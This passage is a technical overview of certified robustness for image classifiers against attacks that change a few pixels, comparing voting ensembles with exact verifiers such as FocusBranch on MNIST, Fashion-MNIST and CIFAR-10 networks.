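*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022) describes a deterministic version of randomized ablation along these lines. Its certificates were somewhat worse than the randomized ones, particularly on ImageNet, but they were exact. Certifying an ImageNet image required at most 100 runs of the network and took 0.13 seconds on average.

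A small calculation suggests why deterministic certificates cover fewer pixels than randomized ones. If a 28 × 28 image is divided into 17 groups, each has about 46 pixels, close to the 45 in the earlier example. Eight changed pixels can fall into eight different groups and alter 47% of the votes. With random choices of 45 pixels, the same changes affect only 37.8% of the votes, because some choices contain several of the changed pixels. Certifying eight pixels therefore requires a unanimous vote from the 17 groups, whereas randomized ablation needs agreement on just under 88% of the choices.

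Randomness is easier to remove for patch attacks, because a patch has so few possible positions that a program can check a fixed list of blanked images. But the result depends on the patch's shape. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that one such method certified between 0% and 72.7% of CIFAR-10 images against 24-pixel rectangles of different shapes. Their partition certified 41.6% against any 24 changed pixels.

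### Certified pixels and accuracy

Both papers report a median certificate, the largest number of pixels for which at least half of the test images have a correct and certified prediction. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) improved the analysis of randomized ablation, and Hammoudeh and Lowd used the improved analysis for comparison. The table gives accuracy on unchanged images, and the partition results use run-off voting.

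| Dataset | Method | Median certificate | Accuracy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Randomized ablation, original | 8 pixels | 96.7% | 95% |
| MNIST | Randomized ablation, improved | 10 pixels | 93.1% | 99.99% |
| MNIST | Partition, 25 submodels | 10 pixels | 96.1% | certain |
| MNIST | Partition, 60 submodels | 12 pixels | 87.2% | certain |
| CIFAR-10 | Randomized ablation, original | 7 pixels | 78.3% | 95% |
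| CIFAR-10 | Randomized ablation, improved | 10 pixels | 64.7% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Partition, 40 submodels | 10 pixels | 75.0% | certain |
| CIFAR-10 | Partition, 115 submodels | 13 pixels | 62.4% | certain |
| ImageNet | Randomized ablation, original | 16 pixels | 61.0% | 95% |

At a median of ten pixels, the partition was more accurate than randomized ablation on both datasets, despite its stronger guarantee. Part of the difference may come from the networks, because Hammoudeh and Lowd used different architectures and training programs for the two methods. The ImageNet result comes from 400 images. Also on ImageNet, Jia and colleagues certified 69.2% of predictions against five changed pixels, but they counted a prediction as correct if the true class was among the top three.

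Dividing the pixels among submodels greatly reduces accuracy. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests, a single network that sees all the pixels reached 99.57% on MNIST and 95.40% on CIFAR-10. With 115 submodels, each sees only eight or nine of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. The next table shows how the number of submodels affects the results on CIFAR-10. Its last three columns give the share of all test images with both a correct prediction and a certificate of at least the stated size.

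| Submodels | Pixels per submodel | Accuracy | 13 pixels | 52 pixels | 130 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 205 | 91.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25 | about 41 | 78.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 115 | about 9 | 62.4% | 50.0% | 8.2% | 0% |
| 250 | about 4 | 53.5% | 45.5% | 25.2% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 35.5% | 32.0% | 23.2% | 12.6% |

A large certificate is of little use unless the classifier is also accurate. A classifier that gives every image the same label is robust to any number of changed pixels, but it is right on only 10% of CIFAR-10 images. The ensemble of 1,024 submodels does only slightly better than that 10% at 130 pixels.

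Certification is fast because it runs each submodel only once. On a desktop computer with one graphics processor, it took 7.3 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image with 115 submodels. Randomized ablation took 5.4 seconds to run its network 100,000 times. Training the 115 submodels took about ten times as long as training the network for randomized ablation, although separate machines could train them in parallel. Ordinary predictions also take more computation, since each one requires all 115 submodels.

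*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) replaces the vote with a set of labelled boxes in the space of images. Its classifier, Box-NN, gives an image the label of the nearest box, where distance is the number of pixels that must change to put the image inside the box. Changing one pixel changes each distance by at most one. If the nearest box is 3 pixels away and the nearest box with another label is 16 away, then after six changes the first box is at most 9 away and every box with another label is at least 10 away, so the label stays the same. According to the paper, Box-NN gives better certificates than earlier methods in several settings.

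### Comparing votes with exact verification

These certificates cover more pixels than exact verifiers have managed on ordinary networks, and they are much faster to compute. Deng and colleagues report that FocusBranch took an average of 75 seconds per image on the fully connected networks it verified at five pixels. But a certificate for an ensemble doesn't apply to a network that is already in use, and replacing that network with an ensemble may lower accuracy.

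The vote count also can't show that an image is not robust. If it certifies robustness to five changed pixels, an attack with six may or may not exist. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, their simple-voting bound is tight in the worst case, where one changed pixel can switch a submodel's vote to any class the attacker wants. Real submodels may be harder to influence.

In Levine and Feizi's experiments, an MNIST classifier had a median certificate of eight pixels, but an attack program had to change a median of 31 pixels to make it misclassify or abstain on a sample of 275 images. The true median could be anywhere between these figures, because the program may have missed smaller attacks. The same program needed a median of nine pixels against an unprotected network with 99.1% accuracy.

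Exact verification could narrow this gap for attacks on the test image. In the example with 18 votes to 7, suppose a verifier proved that none of the 18 submodels changes its vote when only one of its pixels changes. The attacker would then need at least two pixels to change each of six votes, which would raise the certificate from 5 pixels to 11. Each check would be small, because a submodel sees only 31 or 32 pixels with 25 submodels on a 28 × 28 image.

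## How many pixels have been certified

Exact verifiers have proved some predictions of individual networks safe against changes to any six pixels. Voting ensembles can have larger certificates, but these don't apply to a single network. Deng and colleagues ran FocusBranch on 13 networks, 11 of them with budgets of three to six pixels. The number of pixels covered by the proofs differs greatly between networks.

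### What the numbers count

A success rate depends on which images it includes. The tests by Deng and colleagues involve five groups:

- tested images, which are 100 per network for eleven networks and 10 for the other two
- correct images, which the network classifies correctly before anyone changes them
- candidates, which are correct images with no known attack within the budget
- verified images, which are candidates that FocusBranch proved robust
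- undecided images, which are candidates for which it found neither a proof nor an attack in time

The fully connected network bfc1 classifies 99 of its 100 images correctly. For 40 of these, there is a known attack that changes at most six pixels (t = 6), which leaves 59 candidates for verification. FocusBranch verified 13 of them, and the other 46 remained undecided.

The success rate is therefore 22% among the candidates but only 13% among the correct images. The number of robust images is between 13 and 59, because an undecided image may or may not have an attack.

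FocusBranch also skips a case and counts it as undecided if the predicted running time is more than twice the time limit. It might have verified some of the skipped cases, so the published counts may be slightly too low.

### Results by network and budget

The next table gives the number of verified images out of all candidates and the average time per verified image in seconds. The time limit was 30 minutes per case, or an hour for ConvBig. Deng and colleagues use short labels for the networks. For the eight networks they took from earlier work, the table adds the names used in earlier sections, inferred from the dataset, the size and, in most cases, an identical number of correctly classified images. The networks afc1 to afc5 are fully connected and trained against ℓ0 attacks.

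| Dataset | Network | Neurons | t = 3 | t = 4 | t = 5 | t = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | afc1 | 512 | 90/90 (0.3) | 70/72 (10) | 52/57 (18) | 29/46 (54) |
| MNIST | afc2 | 1,024 | 94/94 (0.3) | 87/88 (6.1) | 70/79 (48) | 38/68 (91) |
| MNIST | afc3 | 1,536 | 92/92 (0.5) | 84/84 (13) | 67/74 (35) | 42/66 (193) |
| MNIST | afc4 | 384 | 89/89 (<0.1) | 85/85 (0.5) | 70/73 (5.4) | 49/61 (54) |
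| MNIST | afc5 | 1,000 | 89/89 (0.9) | 80/80 (30) | 61/70 (188) | 29/60 (375) |
| MNIST | bfc1 (6×200 PGD) | 1,000 | 91/91 (4.7) | 81/82 (82) | 47/68 (192) | 13/59 (401) |
| MNIST | bcv1 (ConvSmall) | 3,604 | 87/87 (7.5) | 81/81 (14) | 69/73 (134) | 49/64 (359) |
| MNIST | bcv2 (ConvSmall PGD) | 3,604 | 84/84 (8.7) | 74/74 (20) | 67/67 (49) | 55/62 (131) |
| MNIST | bcv3 (ConvMed PGD) | 4,504 | 90/90 (13) | 85/85 (25) | 72/76 (185) | 41/68 (402) |
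| MNIST | bcv4 (ConvBig) | 34,688 | 8/9 (793) | – | – | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | bcv6 (ConvSmall PGD) | 3,604 | 66/66 (10) | 58/58 (58) | 34/49 (169) | 18/45 (329) |
| Fashion-MNIST | bcv7 (ConvMed PGD) | 4,504 | 68/68 (17) | 54/60 (135) | 32/54 (305) | 4/47 (602) |
| CIFAR-10 | bcv5 (ConvSmall PGD) | 4,852 | 4/5 (302) | – | – | – |

In total, FocusBranch verified 2,799 of 3,189 candidates, or 87.8%. The rate was 99.8% at t = 3, 98.8% at t = 4, 86.6% at t = 5 and 56.8% at t = 6. At t = 6, the results ranged from 55 of 62 candidates on an MNIST network to 4 of 47 on a Fashion-MNIST network.

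These totals count the same images many times, because each image can appear at four budgets and ten of the networks classify MNIST digits. The 2,799 proofs cover 952 image-network pairs, drawn from at most 210 different images.

The rates also leave out every image with a known attack. The next table gives the outcomes for all 1,058 correct classifications by the eleven networks with results at all four budgets.

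| t | Proved robust | Known attack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| 4 | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| 5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 6 | 35% | 39% | 26% |

Every case now has an exact answer for t = 3, and ten remain open for t = 4. At t = 6, more of the correct predictions have a known attack than a proof of robustness.

The average times should be read with similar care because they include only successful proofs. On bfc1 at t = 6, the 13 proofs took an average of 401 seconds. If each undecided case counted as the full 30 minutes, the average would be about 25 minutes. The average can even fall as the problem gets harder. On afc4, CoVerD with the top-t bound took an average of 90 seconds for its 37 proofs at t = 5 but only 33 seconds for its 19 proofs at t = 6, because only the easiest cases finished.

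### Larger networks and colour images

Deng and colleagues tested ConvBig and the CIFAR-10 network only at t = 3, because even at t = 3 the bounds on both networks are so loose that FocusBranch relies heavily on the mixed-integer solver.

ConvBig is much larger and deeper than the other networks. FocusBranch verified eight of its nine candidates. Seven of these proofs took 5 to 10 minutes each, and the eighth took 52 minutes, close to the one-hour limit.

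The CIFAR-10 network has only slightly more neurons than ConvMed, but perturbing three colour pixels can change nine channel values. FocusBranch verified four of five candidates with up to 50 solver processes at once, compared with five for the other networks.

More time would probably have settled the two undecided cases. With more time and more GPUs, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's version of CoVerD decided every case it attempted on these two networks at t = 3. Together, the two sets of results settle all nine images that the CIFAR-10 network classifies correctly, of which five are robust to any three changed pixels and four are not.

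Larger images are also harder to verify. A 224 × 224 image, a common input size for photographs, has 50,176 pixels and about 2.1 × 10¹³ sets of three. That is nearly nine times the number of five-pixel sets in a 28 × 28 image, before accounting for colour or the larger networks that such images usually need. Deng and colleagues acknowledge they did not test the largest networks. They suggest combining their branching method with tighter bounds, and leave language models to future work.

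### How attacks limit the count

A proof gives a lower bound on the number of changed pixels an image can withstand, and an attack gives an upper bound.

Deng and colleagues looked for attacks on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images with σ-zero, a program by Cinà and colleagues (2025). It uses gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's scores. The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a pixel changes at all. Attacks of this type can therefore replace the count with a smooth approximation. If a pixel changes by d, for example, a program could count it as

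d²/(d² + 0.001)

This gives 0 for an unchanged pixel, 0.09 for a change of 0.01, 0.91 for a change of 0.1 and 0.999 for a change of 1. The sum over all pixels approximates the number of substantially changed pixels, and a program can gradually reduce this sum while looking for a different label.

Deng and colleagues skipped each image at and above the smallest budget for which they knew of an attack. They included attacks that other verifiers had found, or that FocusBranch had found at smaller budgets. For the eleven networks tested at all budgets, these known attacks covered every non-robust image at t = 3, because all the remaining images proved robust. At larger budgets, some undecided images may have attacks that no program has found.

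For some images, the two bounds meet, so the size of the smallest attack is known exactly. Deng and colleagues show examples that FocusBranch proved robust at one pixel budget and for which the mixed-integer solver found an attack with one more pixel.

σ-zero was less suitable for CIFAR-10 because it counts changed channel values instead of pixels. Any attack it finds with three changed values would still be valid at t = 3. But completely repainting three pixels counts as nine changes, so a search for attacks with few changed values can overlook this one. Using σ-zero would have left more non-robust images among the candidates without causing any false exclusions. Deng and colleagues instead used the attacks that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen had reported, which excluded four of the nine correct images.

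The verifier's success rate also depends on the strength of the attack. On bfc1 at t = 6, if the search had missed 10 of the 40 known attacks, the same 13 proofs would be 19% of the candidates instead of 22%. If a better attack succeeded on all 46 undecided images, the rate would rise to 100% with no additional proofs.

### Size, architecture and dataset

Networks with more neurons generally take more work to verify, but size alone is a poor predictor of difficulty. The networks afc1, afc2 and afc3 have two, four and six hidden layers of 256 neurons each. At t = 6, the average time per proof rose with depth, from 54 to 91 to 193 seconds, but the share of candidates verified did not follow the same pattern, at 63%, 56% and 64%.

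The type of network can matter more than its size. At t = 6, FocusBranch verified 77% of the candidates on ConvSmall but only 22% on bfc1, which is fully connected and has less than a third as many neurons. But in the earlier test, which used one top-t check of the whole image at t = 1, bfc1 did better than ConvSmall.

Both results are consistent with how the networks are connected. Convolutional networks are harder to verify when every pixel can change, but can be easier when only a few pixels chosen by the verifier can change, because those pixels affect only part of the first layer. The two networks were also trained differently, so architecture may not be the only cause.

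The verified share also depends on the dataset. At t = 6, it was 89% for ConvSmall PGD on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST, although both versions have 3,604 neurons. For ConvMed PGD, it was 60% and 9%. Fashion-MNIST images are also easier to attack. Changing six pixels is known to be enough to fool the Fashion-MNIST version of ConvSmall PGD on 46% of correctly classified images, compared with 34% for the MNIST version. Smaller margins on Fashion-MNIST may explain both differences, since they would make successful attacks and failed bounds more likely.

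### Training against small changes to every pixel

ConvSmall and ConvSmall PGD for MNIST are the same size but were trained differently. According to Deng and colleagues, some networks from earlier work were trained in the ℓ∞ setting against the PGD attack, which changes every pixel slightly. The next table gives the number of robust images for each network, or a range if some images remain undecided. The results at t = 1 come from Calzone.

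| Budget | ConvSmall | ConvSmall PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct images | 98 | 94 |
| t = 1 | 95 | 93 |
| t = 3 | 87 | 84 |
| t = 4 | 81 | 74 |
| t = 5 | 69–73 | 67 |
| t = 6 | 49–64 | 55–62 |

These results show no clear gain in few-pixel robustness from PGD training. At t = 4, where the answer is exact for both networks, 83% of the images that ConvSmall classifies correctly are robust, compared with 79% for ConvSmall PGD. A difference this small could be due to chance.

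The PGD network was easier to verify than ConvSmall at larger budgets. At t = 5, FocusBranch decided every candidate for the PGD network and averaged 49 seconds per proof. For ConvSmall, it averaged 134 seconds and left four images undecided. But at t = 3 and t = 4, its proofs were slightly slower for the PGD network.

### Certified training with ℓ0 bounds

Training on attacked images improves the network's answers to the attacks that a search program finds. Certified training instead computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margins over all permitted changes to each training image, then adjusts the network's weights to raise that bound.

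The top-t bound can serve this purpose because it is quick to compute and changes smoothly with the weights, except where two pixels swap places in the ranking. Chiang and colleagues developed their early version of it for certified defences.

Training a network to raise this lower bound encourages it to spread its reliance over many pixels. Suppose that two linear classifiers both have a margin of 1 on an image. The first classifier's margin depends on two pixels, each of which can lower it by 0.6, while the second's depends on 60 pixels, each of which can lower it by 0.02. Changing all the pixels can lower either margin by 1.2. But if only two pixels can change (t = 2), the lower bound is −0.2 for the first classifier and 0.96 for the second.

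The networks afc1 to afc5 follow a training recipe that comes with auto_LiRPA. For afc4, Deng and colleagues ran the library's training script. They obtained afc1, afc2 and afc3 from networks in the 2020 verification competition, and afc5 by retraining bfc1. They report that the recipe works only for fully connected networks, so their tests do not show how it would affect convolutional ones.

The library's ℓ0 code can give false bounds on standardised inputs, as described earlier. If this happened during training, it may have made the training less effective, but it could not invalidate the certificates, because FocusBranch computes its own bounds from the finished weights.

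Comparing bfc1 with afc5 gives the best evidence of what the training does, because afc5 is a retrained version of the same network.

| t | Known attacks: bfc1 | Known attacks: afc5 | Verified: bfc1 | Verified: afc5 | Undecided: bfc1 | Undecided: afc5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 91 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 17 | 20 | 81 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 31 | 30 | 47 | 61 | 21 | 9 |
| 6 | 40 | 40 | 13 | 29 | 46 | 31 |

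Retraining barely changed the number of images with known attacks, but it more than doubled the number of proofs at t = 6. At t = 3, where the counts are exact, afc5 is robust on two fewer images than bfc1. The extra proofs at larger budgets suggest that the network became easier to verify, not necessarily more robust. Robustness may still differ at those budgets, because some images remain undecided.

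This comparison covers only one network and one round of retraining. Because bfc1 is identified with 6×200 PGD, it had probably already been trained on attacked images, so the comparison does not measure how certified training affects an ordinarily trained network. The results include no such counterpart for the other four ℓ0-trained networks.

### Comparing results between papers

The computation limits in the papers on exact verification differ widely. Deng and colleagues allowed each case in their main tests up to 30 minutes on four H100 GPUs, or two GPU-hours. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen allowed five hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 40 GPU-hours. The GPUs also differ in speed, so these GPU-hours are not directly comparable.

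The CIFAR-10 comparison shows that the time limit alone can turn a success into a failure. Deng and colleagues could not run CoVerD with the top-t bound on their own machine with 50 solver processes, so they took the published times and counted every proof longer than 30 minutes as a timeout. Under this rule, CoVerD verified three of the five images, one of them in 1,698 seconds. On a machine 7% slower, the proof for that image would also have exceeded the limit. Deng and colleagues state that the published times are not directly comparable with their own.

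Papers also differ in how they count images that can be attacked. The CoVerD experiments include non-robust images, and a case counts as finished once an attack is found. Deng and colleagues remove images with known attacks beforehand. For bfc1 at t = 6, the verification rate is 22% among the remaining candidates, but counting both proofs and known attacks would give 53 decided images out of 99, or 54%.

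Small samples make percentages uncertain even when the test conditions match. If the nine candidates for ConvBig were a random sample, verifying eight of them would give a 95% confidence interval of 52% to almost 100% for the long-run success rate. For four out of five on CIFAR-10, the interval starts at 28%. For 55 out of 62, it is much narrower, roughly 78% to 95%. These intervals do not account for the tests using the first images of each dataset instead of a random selection.
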